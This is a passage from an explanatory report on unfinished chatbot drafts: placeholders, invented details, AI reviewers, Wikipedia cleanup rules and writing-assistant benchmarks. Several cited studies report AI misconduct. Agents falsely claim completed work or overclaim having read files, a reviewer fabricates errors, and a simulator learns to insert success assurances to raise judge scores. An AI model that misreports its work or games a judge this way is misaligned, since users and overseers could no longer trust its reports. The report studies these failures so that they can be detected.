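A repair loop can't fix faulty drafts that the checker misses, however many rounds it runs. In the invented figures for the 200 drafts, the checker flags 27 faulty drafts and misses three. If each round repairs two-thirds of the flagged faulty drafts, the 27 become nine, then three, then one, but the three missed drafts never enter the loop. The loop also includes the 20 clean drafts that the checker flagged by mistake, and the model might delete "[the boiler]" from a quotation to satisfy the rule.

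Deleting the bracket is also the easiest way to get a real placeholder past the checker, and inventing a name is the next easiest, but neither supplies the missing fact. The loop should therefore ask the user for missing facts and return a gap to the model only when the model has the information to fill it. For example, it should ask the user for the name of Joan's landlord and return her rent calculation to the model.

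### What no pattern can find

Suppose the chatbot had addressed Joan's letter to "Mr. Henderson", dated her call November 5, and written this under the heading about rent: "I believe that the circumstances justify a fair reduction, and I trust that we can agree on an amount that reflects the inconvenience." The letter would have no brackets, all its headings, a reasonable length and the code end_turn, but two of its details would be invented and the paragraph about rent, though fluent, would leave out the request for $210.

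A program that compared the letter with Joan's request could flag every name, date and amount that appears only in the letter. It would catch Mr. Henderson and the date of the call. But it would also flag the $210 in a correct letter, because Joan gave the rent and the number of days and left the arithmetic to the chatbot. The vague paragraph would still pass, since it contains no names, dates or amounts. Finding that fault requires a person or an AI reviewer who understands what the paragraph was supposed to do.

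## How well do AI reviewers catch unfinished text?

An *AI reviewer* is a language model used to judge or grade a text, or to search it for faults. How reliably it finds faults depends on the material supplied with the draft and on the wording of the request.

### What a reviewer needs

To judge whether Joan's letter is complete, a reviewer needs her request as well as the letter, and preferably a list of required contents that someone wrote from the request before reading the draft. For each item on the list, the reviewer should quote the words that satisfy it, so that a person or a program can check that they appear in the letter.

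For the smooth version of the letter, with its "Mr. Henderson" and its vague paragraph about rent, a good review might look like this:

| Required by the request | Verdict | Words in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The date the boiler failed | Present | "It broke down on November 3" |
| The email of November 10 | Present | "wrote to you about it on November 10" |
| A third of the rent back for 21 days | Missing | Nearest: "an amount that reflects the inconvenience" |
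| The arithmetic | Missing | None |
| No details that Joan didn't supply | Broken twice | "Mr. Henderson", "November 5" |

The last row compares the two texts in the opposite direction, from the letter back to the request.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a paper on confirmation bias in AI judges, includes a real review in much the same format. The judge had to decide whether an agent had finished a text-editing task. It opened the files the agent had produced and recorded whether the agent had met each requirement, with evidence such as the name and size of a script. It correctly concluded that the work was 100% complete.

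An AI reviewer must also be allowed to report that it found no problems. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) includes two versions of a prompt for picking out the inconsistent sentences from a list of suspects. One allows an empty list, while the other includes the instruction "You must output at least 1 sentence". A model that follows this instruction will raise a false alarm about every clean document.

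### One grade or many questions

*Completeness* is the degree to which everything the request called for is present and usable. A reviewer can grade it out of ten, but an eight doesn't show what is missing. Such a grade may also be too generous. GPT-4o mini's single grades barely dropped when a ban on commas or bullet points caused answers to lose content. Narrow questions work better. A person can check the answer to "Does the letter name an amount?" in a few seconds.

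Narrow questions still need a rule for what counts as present. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) sets such rules for an AI judge that scores slides, reports, web pages and other work by AI agents. In a slide deck, a blank chart counts as missing content, but text that overlaps or is hard to read counts as present because a separate score covers the design.

This keeps one fault from lowering two scores. It also means a slide can count as complete even if hardly anyone can read it, so the score measures whether content is present more than whether it is usable.

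The judge's instructions for reports are to check every requirement and not to accept a heading as proof that one has been met. If the task requires a figure by genre and by year, a report that gives it only by genre has a gap. Joan's original letter, with a proper heading and a promise underneath, would fail. For web design tasks, which come without images, the judge shouldn't penalize placeholders, only rate how well they fit the page. Labeled gray boxes are better than "empty black voids".

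The judge checks the requirements one by one but reports a single score from 1 to 5, with a brief reason. A report that lacks one or two minor details gets a 4. The score is enough to compare agents, but anyone repairing the report would want a full list of what is missing.

Four researchers checked the judge's scores on 100 tasks and found about 6% of them unreasonable. This is encouraging, but the researchers could see the judge's score and reasons while they decided, which may have swayed them. The 6% also covers all the criteria, including color schemes, so the error rate for completeness could be higher or lower.

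### Searching without a list

Often there is no list of requirements, and the reviewer has to find whatever is wrong. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on this task with 375 long documents, mostly financial and economic reports. Financial experts had put one inconsistency into each. In one school district's enrollment table, for example, the total is 5,155 although the rows add up to 5,208. The models had to list every inconsistency they could find and quote the evidence.

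GPT-5 did best, finding 64% of the inserted faults. Kensho, the company behind the research, reports that the newer GPT-5.5 finds 76% in its 2026 update, *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?*

Structural faults, the category closest to unfinished text, were the hardest to find. Lovering and colleagues include in this category missing information that a reader would expect and references to the wrong table. GPT-5 found 54% of structural faults, compared with 68% of numerical faults and 70% of the rest. The researchers don't report missing information separately, so it may be easier or harder to find than the 54% suggests. All seven commercial models missed the inserted fault in 78 documents. These documents were typically almost three times as long as the others, and nearly half of their faults were structural. Kensho still lists long documents and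 structural faults as weaknesses.

Tests with inserted faults may also overstate how well the models perform. When the researchers tested them on 45 financial reports with real errors that analysts had come across, mostly wrong sums in long tables, even the best models found only about one in ten.

An earlier test gave much worse results. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 had the best recall (21.1%) and precision (6.1%). The models tested are now old, and the task was harder because the errors included flawed proofs and reused images.

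Another reason the precision figure is probably too low is that Son and colleagues counted every finding that wasn't among the 91 errors as a false alarm. They thought it very unlikely that the models had found other real errors. But Lovering and colleagues examined 196 inconsistencies that GPT-5 reported in 50 computer science papers and judged 136 to be real, though none changed a paper's conclusions. On the financial and other documents in their main test, about half of GPT-5's findings were real. The experts initially agreed on only 59% of the findings they graded, so it can be hard to tell whether a reviewer is right.

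Running an AI reviewer several times catches more errors. In tests by Son and colleagues, a single run of o3 found about 18% of the errors on average, and four runs together found about 38%. Each run also adds false alarms that somebody has to sort through.

False alarms can far outnumber real findings. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) reports a search for contradictions in the rules that tell AI models how to behave. A model asked directly for contradictions among related rules reported 221, of which three were real. When models read the whole document, they often saw a conflict between two passages and overlooked a nearby exception that resolved it. Someone reviewing a long report for gaps could make the same mistake by flagging a figure as missing when it is in the next section. The paper's system reduced false alarms by having a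 model verify each suspected conflict.

Reviewers do far better when they know what to compare. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a model trained to compare X-ray reports with supplied evidence. It caught 97.4% of omissions and wrongly flagged only 0.6% of consistent items. The model had special training and a narrow task, so an ordinary chatbot might not do as well with Joan's letter. Still, there is good reason to include her request, since the reviewer could check the letter against it.

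### Faults that aren't there

A reviewer can also invent its findings. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed and an absurd phrase in each of 150 academic papers. For instance, they misspelled "efficiency" as "efficency", changed "robust" to "fragile" and replaced "supply chain" with "dolphin choir". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

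| Condition | Papers | Errors found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 2 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| Small batches | 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| Large batches | 48 | 4 of 144 | 2.8% | 1% to 7% |

With the large batches, Gemini returned neat tables of errors that nobody had planted, with page numbers and explanations, and gave no warning that anything had gone wrong. The errors included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", neither of which appears in any of the papers. Gemini had apparently made up the kind of errors the researchers were looking for.

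The study tested only one model, on its free tier, and scored one run per condition. The first condition included only two papers, and Gemini found all three errors in one and none in the other. The difference between 50% and 60% is therefore not meaningful.

Gemini found almost none of the errors in the large batches, but the cause is uncertain. It had to fetch every paper from a web address, so it may have failed to load most of them and made up the results. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from overload. Each large batch had eight papers, only one more than a small batch in which Gemini found 15 of the 21 errors. One extra paper is unlikely to explain the drop, so failed retrieval seems more likely, although overload remains possible if Gemini received all six large batches in one conversation. Pasting the text directly into the prompt would avoid the retrieval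 problem.

None of the planted errors were placeholders or omissions. In the first two conditions, Gemini found nine of the 12 absurd phrases but only six of the 12 misspellings and six of the 12 reversals. A bracketed blank also looks out of place, so it might be about as easy to spot as an absurd phrase, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

Parekh and colleagues recommend having a program search the source text for every phrase that a reviewer reports, which would expose any phrase the reviewer invented. A reviewer can't quote a missing paragraph, so to check for omissions, it can instead quote the words that satisfy each requirement it marks as present. If the program can't find those words in the draft, the requirement counts as a possible gap. A person then has to check only the requirements that the reviewer marked as missing or supported with a false quotation.

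### Leaked instructions in propaganda

AI reviewers can also help find text that varies too much for a fixed list of patterns to catch. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets as part of a pro-Russian influence campaign. They used an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, to search each article for traces of the instructions behind it. The prompt defined three types of leak, with examples. The model had to return any suspicious passage and assign the article to one type.

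| Type of leak | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task or source | 115 | A note that the original article doesn't mention Macron |
| A claimed identity | 81 | "expert with over 30 years of experience" |
| Stray English | 42 | "But may be que" |

The model flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the collection, and found at least one leak on 50 of the 84 sites. Like leftover markup, these leaks show that nobody cleaned up the text before publishing it, although they aren't gaps.

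The researchers didn't compare the model's results with human labels, so it is unclear how many of its flags are correct or how many leaks it missed. They call the counts approximate. At least one of their examples of stray English, an invitation to subscribe and receive the latest posts by email, sounds more like text from the website's own software than from a chatbot.

One published article began with a leaked checklist of ten instructions and the model's report on how it had followed each one. According to the fifth entry, the model had added a direct condemnation of the French president, and the entry quoted the words "We firmly oppose" as evidence. Those words are in the article, but they refer to conspiracy theories, and the article never mentions the president. A program that only searched for the quotation would have accepted this entry, so a person or another model still has to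 judge whether a quotation supports the claim.

### Do reviewers believe "ready to send"?

A careless reviewer might accept a checklist as proof that a text is complete. In an example from *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026), an AI tool avoided this mistake. The sample paragraph announces three quotations, a counterargument and a works cited entry, but supplies none of them. It makes two bland points about school gardens, then declares that "my evidence fully meets every part of the rubric". The tool highlighted this sentence and noted that the text didn't support it.

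The tool is designed to detect AI writing, however, and it treated the false claim as a sign of AI authorship. In another sample, it treated a student's "I am not sure yet" as a sign of a human author. A reviewer designed for that purpose could therefore be less likely to flag an openly unfinished draft.

AI judges of agents have sometimes been less skeptical. In an example from *GAUGE* (2026), a simulated customer wants all pending t-shirt orders changed to a different color, size and style. The agent replies, "Both modifications have been completed successfully", but one order never changed. Two AI ratings of the customer's satisfaction were seven out of seven, and a human panel's rating was 5.5. These ratings were arguably right, since the customer was satisfied, but they were useless as a measure of whether the agent had finished. In a similar example about an airline booking, one AI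 rating was seven out of seven and a judge from another company gave one out of seven.

*OmniStepBench* (2026) found 143 cases in which an AI judge gave credit that the records of the agent's work didn't support. In many of them, the judge mistook plausible text for completed work. The audit covered only scores that met certain warning rules, so the count isn't an error rate. The auditor was also another AI model.

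*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a result that comes closer to a test of cause and effect. In a system called Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the environment in which agents work learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from AI judges without making the simulation more accurate. Completion claims can evidently influence a judge, at least in that setting.

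None of these studies tested letters or reports. Researchers could do so directly with a simple test: give a reviewer the same incomplete letter with and without "Here is your complete letter, ready to send", and compare the verdicts. They should also include complete letters, because a reviewer that doubted every such claim would be no more useful than one that accepted them all.

Until someone runs that test, it seems sensible to hide the claim while the reviewer works through the requirements, then compare the claim with the results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses a related method to check agents that say they have read a set of files. A program records which files' contents reached the agent. An AI judge then compares this record with the agent's final message and report, so it doesn't have to guess what the agent read. The judge counts an overclaim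 only if the agent explicitly said it had read files in full, had left at least one of them untouched, and hadn't disclosed a limitation that would excuse the gap.

### Dividing the work

The same division of work suits unfinished documents, with a program checking anything it can look up and a reviewer judging whatever depends on meaning.

| Gap | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "[Landlord's Name]", TBD, 2025-XX-XX, turn0search0 | Checker | It finds every listed pattern, however long the document is |
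| An absent heading or an answer that hit the output limit | Checker | A list of headings or a stop code settles the matter |
| "(name)" or "time and place to follow" | Reviewer | People and models can word such gaps in too many ways to list |
| A promise or a vague paragraph under a proper heading | Reviewer with the request | Somebody has to know what the paragraph should contain |
| An invented name or date | Both | A checker can list details that aren't in the request, and a reviewer can recognize that the $210 follows from it |

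The reviewer should read every draft, including those that pass the checker. In the made-up example of 200 drafts, the checker flagged 27 of the 30 drafts with gaps and 20 clean ones. Suppose the reviewer reads the other 153, finds two of the three drafts with gaps that the checker missed, and wrongly flags nine clean ones. Recall rises from 90% to 97%, but precision falls from 57% to 50%, since only 29 of the 58 flagged drafts have gaps.

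The reviewer can make up for this by rereading the checker's alarms. If it dismisses 15 of the 20 false ones, such as "[the boiler]" in a quotation, and no real gaps, 43 flagged drafts remain and precision rises to 67%. It should not be able to dismiss "[Landlord's Name]" in a letter that is about to go out, because the checker is almost certainly right about that one and Joan can settle it by looking.

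## How do readers and editors find chatbot gaps after publication?

Once a document is public, the person who finds a gap is usually a stranger, and most such finds leave no record. Wikipedia is the main exception, because it keeps old versions of its pages public and its volunteers have been collecting leftover chatbot text since 2023.

### What editors find on Wikipedia

Some of the clearest examples in Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing come from talk pages, where editors discuss changes to an article. In February 2024, somebody requested an edit to the article on spaghetti without specifying the change, leaving in the bracketed instruction "Describe the specific section or content that needs editing". In March 2025, somebody complained about misinformation in an article about "[Entertainer's Name]".

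Another message, sent to a help desk for new articles, ends "Best regards, [Your Name] and Chloe". In what appears to be the same exchange, from December 2024, the writers told its volunteers about a message "emphasizing our human collaboration".

Placeholders in articles tend to be in the citations. A Wikipedia citation has fields for the source's address, title and date, and for the access date, when an editor opened the source. Two citations added to the article on Michelle Osis in November 2025 had "URL" as the address and 2025-XX-XX as the access date. Another example in the guide has INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30 as its address and SOURCE_PUBLISHER as its publisher. The 30 suggests that the model was numbering the sources it had no address for.

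Two citations added to the article on Nelly Joy in February 2026 have the placeholders PASTE_SPOTIFY_TRACK_URL_HERE and PASTE_YOUTUBE_VIDEO_URL_HERE as their addresses, but both have a complete access date, February 9, 2026. Someone may have listened to the song that day, but it is at least as likely that the model invented the date.

Ordinary readers can't see other gaps because they are in comments that appear only in a page's code. In July 2025, the field for a local leader's name in one article contained only the comment "Add if available with citation". A May 2026 draft on triple-entry accounting has a list of notes to its author, including one to replace an indirect source with the regulator's own report if it is online.

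The guide also includes a message, posted in June 2025, that gives a tip about signing comments and breaks off after the words "Wikipedia markup that automatically". Readers can't tell whether the chatbot stopped there or the user didn't copy the rest.

Leftover markup is more varied than turn0search0, and the codes often point to a particular product:

| Code in the text | Product | An example in the guide |
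|---|---|---|
| `oai_citation` or `contentReference` | ChatGPT | A talk page, June 2025 |
| `attributableIndex` | ChatGPT | A draft biography, 2025 |
| `attached_file` | Possibly Perplexity | A businessman's biography, October 2025 |
| `grok_render_citation_card_json` | Grok | A draft about a Turkish drone, May 2026 |

### How they search

The guide links to ready-made searches for some of these leftovers. One is `"contentReference" OR "oaicite" OR "oai_citation"`, which returns every page with at least one of the three strings. Another is `insource:/【[0-9]+†/`, where `insource` makes Wikipedia's search engine search each page's source code instead of the text readers see. The pattern between the slashes matches a heavy black bracket, one or more digits and a dagger, so it would find `【85†L261-269】`, a code editors have seen since June 2025. The guide recommends this search for drafts only.

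Searching Wikipedia for square brackets would be useless for finding placeholders, because the code for every ordinary link contains them. Editors have to search for specific text instead, such as PASTE_ or a date with XX in it, so they will mostly find placeholders that resemble ones somebody has already reported.

A script also helps editors by highlighting citation links that contain text some chatbots add to web addresses, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, by the Wikipedia volunteer group that deals with chatbot text.

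Finding leftover chatbot text is easier than the checking that follows. A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes how Wikipedia volunteers do this checking. They use a tool called WikiBlame to trace who added the passage. They also look at that person's other recent additions and the first version of the article, and they open the cited sources. This can reveal errors that a search for placeholders would miss. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, chatbot-written paragraphs cited real but off-topic German and French publications, and the French one was about a different creature.

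This is why the guide says editors should not treat the visible signs as the whole problem. An editor could replace the YouTube placeholder in the Nelly Joy article with a working link in a minute. But if nobody checked whether the video supports the sentence, the article would be no more reliable, and the next editor would have less reason to be suspicious.

### Which leftovers can get a page deleted?

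Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a week of discussion. A few kinds of obviously bad page qualify for a faster procedure called speedy deletion, in which one person flags the page and an administrator checks and deletes it. In August 2025, editors adopted a rule called G15 that extended this procedure to unreviewed chatbot pages.

404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes two kinds of evidence that Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule accepted. One is text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other is a clearly wrong citation, which leads nowhere or to something unrelated, such as a paper on a beetle cited in an article about computer science.

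*How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, another report from that month, quotes the policy's warning that stylistic features such as frequent dashes or promotional wording "should not, on their own, serve as the sole basis" for the decision. 林 notes that a high score from an AI detector isn't valid grounds either.

Placeholders very probably count as the first kind of evidence, "Communication intended for the user", because the guide lists fill-in-the-blank text in its section of the same name. That makes sense, since "[Entertainer's Name]" is in effect a message from the chatbot to the user about what to type.

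According to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, the rule was for pages that "could only plausibly have been generated" by a language model and that nobody had reasonably reviewed. A forgotten blank is good evidence that nobody properly reviewed the page, but not always that a language model wrote it, because Wikipedia has its own templates for new articles, including one for artists' biographies. A person could have saved that template with half the fields empty.

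The rule is also about whole pages, so one bad citation in an established article is a reason to undo an edit rather than delete the article. The cleanup group's guide recommends speedy deletion only for pages that aren't worth keeping, even when a chatbot wrote everything. Editors should rewrite the others or cut them to a short stub.

At the time, Wikipedia had no general ban on chatbot text. A guideline of November 24, 2025, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), stated only that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". An editor could check a chatbot's paragraph and then add it to an existing article.

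That changed on March 20, 2026, when editors accepted a policy against using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) describes support as overwhelming. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) lists two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate an article, and they may accept a model's basic corrections to their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content of its own.

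Under the original G15, the offense was publishing a chatbot's page without review, and a forgotten bracketed placeholder was nearly ideal evidence of that. The ban made it an offense to have a chatbot write the text at all, so editors now need evidence of where the text came from. A bracketed placeholder is weaker evidence of that than a ChatGPT code.

In August 2026, Wikipedia editors amended the deletion rule to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026), a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, says the rule now has more technical indicators of what is unambiguous. The report doesn't list them, but leftover markup would be an obvious choice.

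A few leftovers can also start an inquiry that leads to the removal of an editor's work from many pages. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, volunteers may undo a series of edits without reviewing each one if the person who made them has a history of using AI and the edits match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-generated. The person must also have been blocked for using AI, become inactive or agreed to the cleanup, unless other editors have approved the removal in a discussion. Anyone can restore the text, but they must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

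Removing text this way loses some good edits but saves volunteers' time. That seems reasonable because a chatbot can produce paragraphs much faster than people can check them, and the right to restore text limits the damage.

Wikipedia has also begun to catch leftover chatbot text before publication. Since September 24, 2026, the visual editor on its English edition has by default shown a warning when someone pastes in text containing a major chatbot's hidden codes. This should stop a good deal of leftover markup, but not placeholders like "[Your Name]", which are ordinary text.

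### Newspapers and journals

In November 2025, the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* printed a story about car sales that ended with a chatbot's offer to write an "even snappier" version. Readers noticed the offer and shared pictures of the page. The newspaper removed it from the online version and added an editor's note. In the note, the newspaper admitted that someone had edited the story with AI, against its policy, and promised to investigate.

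In an older case, from August 2023, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for faulty papers, found the words "Regenerate response" in the middle of an article in the scientific journal *Physica Scripta*. They were the label of a ChatGPT button, which someone had evidently copied along with the answer. The authors confirmed that they had used ChatGPT to help draft the paper, and the publisher decided to retract it because they hadn't disclosed this.

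Neither leftover is a placeholder, but readers found both in the way they would find one, by seeing a phrase that had no business being there. 404 Media has used the same method deliberately, searching for stock chatbot phrases to find AI-generated scientific papers and social media posts. (The leaked instructions in the French propaganda articles are leftovers of the same kind.)

Readers need to know much more to spot an invented detail than to spot a placeholder. A feature on made-up references in *Nature* (2026) describes how Cabanac found a citation with a title like that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The citation gave the journal as *Nature*, although he had never formally published the work, and its identifying code didn't lead to the preprint. He immediately suspected that an AI had made it up.

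In cases like *Physica Scripta*, the peer reviewers may have read the paper before it contained the chatbot's text. *The Latest Crisis* (2024), an article on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, points out that such text may be added after peer review. Authors can add it when they revise a paper, and reviewers who see the new version may look only at the changes they asked for. It can also get in at the proof stage. Most journals pay outside companies to do the typesetting, and many journals don't read every page that comes back.

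### What does a leftover prove?

Ilyas Lebleu, a founding member of the cleanup group who helped word the original G15, told 404 Media that if users haven't checked for such basic things, "we can safely assume that they haven't reviewed anything". This is a sensible rule of thumb for deleting pages, because someone who reads a page with any care will notice "Here is your Wikipedia article on" in the first line.

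Leftover chatbot text does not always mean that nobody checked the document, because some leftovers are hard to see. A person could check every sentence of a biography and still miss a comment in the code. ChatGPT may also add the tag `utm_source=chatgpt.com` to the end of web addresses. The link works normally, so a careful editor can open it and read the source without noticing the tag. An article may also have been thoroughly checked before someone pasted in one last paragraph. A visible placeholder shows that nobody carefully read that passage in its final form, which is weaker evidence of poor checking overall in a long report than in a short letter.

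What a leftover shows about authorship depends on its type. According to the guide, the `utm_source` tag is near-definitive proof that ChatGPT was involved, but some editors use AI tools only to find sources for text that already exists. Similarly, the offer at the end of the *Dawn* story showed that a chatbot had handled the text, but not that it had reported the story or written the first draft.

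A bracketed blank is weaker evidence still, because people were forgetting to fill in templates long before chatbots existed. How strong the evidence is depends on who is writing. In an invented example, a newspaper and Joan's tenants' association each receive 1,000 letters. Most of the association's members use a template from its website. People forget to fill in a blank in 3% of letters drafted by a chatbot or from a template, and never in letters they write from scratch.

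| | Newspaper | Tenants' association |
|---|---|---|
| Letters drafted by a chatbot | 400 | 100 |
| Letters adapted from a template | 100 | 800 |
| Chatbot letters with a forgotten blank | 12 | 3 |
| Template letters with a forgotten blank | 3 | 24 |
| Share of forgotten blanks that came from a chatbot | 80% | 11% |

An editor who blamed a chatbot for every "[Your Name]" placeholder would be right four times out of five at the newspaper but only one time in nine at the association.

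The wording of a blank can help show whether a chatbot left it. Few people would type PASTE_SPOTIFY_TRACK_URL_HERE into a citation. Hidden comments are weaker evidence in the boxes of basic facts beside Wikipedia articles, because they are common there and some templates insert them automatically. The guide considers comments that say "Add" followed by the missing item typical of chatbots, and any other wording more likely to be human.

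Other software can also cause errors that readers today might well blame on a chatbot. From 2018 to 2023, a flaw in Wikipedia's visual editor led many people to insert irrelevant medical references by accident. A list of Disney television films, for example, cited an article about rat livers.

### Why published cases can't give a rate

None of these collections shows how often chatbots leave gaps, because a gap enters one only if the user misses it, the document becomes public, and somebody then notices the gap and records it. Each step excludes an unknown number of cases.

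Suppose two chatbots each write 10,000 articles that people publish. The first leaves a placeholder in 20% of its drafts, and its users fix 99% of these before publication. The second leaves one in 2% of its drafts, and its users fix 90%.

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a placeholder | 2,000 | 200 |
| Fixed before publication | 1,980 | 180 |
| Published with a placeholder | 20 | 20 |

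Suppose one chatbot leaves placeholders ten times as often as another, but after editing, 20 cases from each remain in published articles. A collector would find the same number for both. Placeholders removed in editing leave no trace in the published articles, so even a perfect search of those articles couldn't show which chatbot leaves them more often.

Collectors don't know how many drafts there were either. They see only public text, so they would never count a private letter like Joan's to her landlord, even though "[Your Name]" probably appears most often in letters. On Wikipedia, speedy deletion also removes some of the clearest cases from the pages that ordinary readers can search.

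Changes in the number of finds over time are just as hard to interpret. It can rise because the guide has added a new search string, even if chatbots write as they did before. It can also fall because of the new paste warning, which stops people from publishing leftover markup but doesn't stop chatbots from producing it.

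## How should a test of writing assistants treat an unfinished document?

A test can measure things that can't be measured from published documents, because its designers choose the requests, keep every draft and can check them all before anyone edits them. The designers still have to decide how to score an unfinished draft. They can go wrong by measuring the wrong thing, or by giving a made-up name more points than a blank left where the name is unknown.

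### Delivered, complete and usable

Tests often merge three questions: whether the assistant delivered a document, whether the document contains everything requested, and whether the person who asked for it could use it.

For Joan's original letter the answers are yes, no and no, because a landlord who read it wouldn't learn what she wants. Other letters would get different answers. One that lacks only the landlord's name is incomplete, but Joan can make it usable in ten seconds. One that has every part but asks for $2,100 instead of $210 is worse than useless. A single completeness score combines the second and third questions, so it doesn't show which one a letter failed.

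Agents often fail to deliver a required file. *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 240 office tasks that called for presentations, documents, spreadsheets or several files that had to agree. The models ran in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. At least one required file was missing or empty in 10.4% to 56.3% of tasks, depending on the combination of model and harness. Both extremes came from the OpenHands harness, with Claude Sonnet 5 at the low end and GLM 5.3 at the high end. In the Claude Code harness, GLM 5.3 had missing or empty files in only 11.7% of tasks, so the rate depends on the harness as well as the model.

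Missing files also distort the other measures. GLM 5.3 in a third harness, OpenCode, had wrong facts or calculations in only 15.4% of tasks, the lowest rate of all. But it also failed to deliver a required file in 55% of tasks, which left fewer files that could contain errors. When the researchers tried two methods of improving a harness from feedback, missing files fell from 26.7% of tasks to 21.7% and 18.3%, while factual errors rose from 50.8% to 54.2% and 55.8%. A developer who looked only at the error rate would have rejected both methods, but the researchers attribute the rise partly to the extra files, which gave the graders more to check.

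A similar problem arises when an agent runs out of time. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) compared two agents on 43 graphic design assignments, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. Astra finished all 43. Claude finished 35 and hit the 60-minute limit on the other eight, which the researchers left unscored. On one group of 11 assignments, Claude averaged 1.00 and Astra 0.95 across the seven that both finished. If the four that Claude didn't finish counted as zeros, Claude would average 0.64 and Astra 0.96 across all 11. A test should report both pairs of averages, because the first measures only the quality of finished work and the second also counts failures to finish.

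*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handled interruptions differently. It gave agents 77 everyday jobs, such as planning a trip or comparing products, and reran any attempt that crashed or timed out until one ran to completion. A completed run that left no valid file scored zero, which happened in 7.1% of runs by six cheap configurations and 0.3% of runs by four of the best. These rates don't measure how often an agent runs out of time, which a user would also like to know.

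### Files that pass and work that doesn't

A program can check that the files open and that their number, format and dimensions are right. In DRAFT-Bench, every scored run in the main set of assignments got full marks on these checks. An AI judge then compared the work with the client's requirements and found at least one violation in 13 of Astra's 32 runs and 5 of Claude's 28. On the 28 assignments that both systems finished, the counts were 11 for Astra and 5 for Claude.

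These flags are the opinions of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old, and no designer has confirmed them. Some depend on how the assignment is read. In one case, the client picked a packaging concept and asked for a different shade of green. The original brief called for five products once the client had chosen, but the agent was told to make only the requested change. Astra changed the color on its two-product sample, while Claude delivered all five products, and the judge flagged only Astra. Pan and Wang think an expert would have to reconcile the two instructions before calling Astra's version an omission, which seems right. The flags are good evidence that structural checks miss things, but they don't reliably measure how much each agent left out.

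Software documentation provides a clearer case of text that is present but doesn't do its job. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave agents a change to a program, or a reader's complaint about its manual, and had them update the manual where necessary. An audit of 1,267 updates found that 45.5% left a gap that would stop a reader from completing the task, while only 6.1% contained fabricated content. In 33.1% of cases, the agents missed the decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. A test that checked only for fabricated content would have passed most of the faulty updates.

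In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored completeness and usability separately. They rebuilt 11 professional projects, such as an audit and a refinancing, from real materials and split them into 150 steps in which agents had to build on their own earlier files. Across seven systems, the final packages averaged 75.8 out of 100 for completeness and 54.4 for usability. Completeness was the highest of the five quality scores for every system. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final package score, 65.0.

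In one of the project files, a client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent recorded the new amount in a change note but left the old one in the schedule used for the calculations. A reviewer working from a list of required contents would find the correction and tick it off, but the client would still get the wrong totals.

It also matters when a test grades the work. In a forensic accounting project, Claude failed to submit a workbook of transactions and scored zero for that step. During the next step, it noticed that the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows. Its final package scored 84.1, the highest of any system on that project. The test recorded the missing file because it graded each step, but without a grade for the final package it would have missed most of the benefit of the repair.

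### Asking the experts

The most direct way to find out whether a document is usable is to ask people who do that kind of work. For *GDPval*, a test from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, without being told which was which. They judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the highest-scoring model, to be as good as the professional's or better. All the models compared are now old.

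Work that loses such a comparison may still be usable. When other experts looked again at the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", though about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A model can also win with an unfinished document, because the professional's version might have gaps too. To measure gaps, the test's designers have to ask the experts about them.

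Patwardhan and colleagues also wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work before submitting it. The model had to turn every page into an image and look at it, run a program to check for blank pages, and match each deliverable in the request with the part of its work that addressed it. If part of a task was unsolvable, the model had to say so in its message and still get as close to a complete solution as it could.

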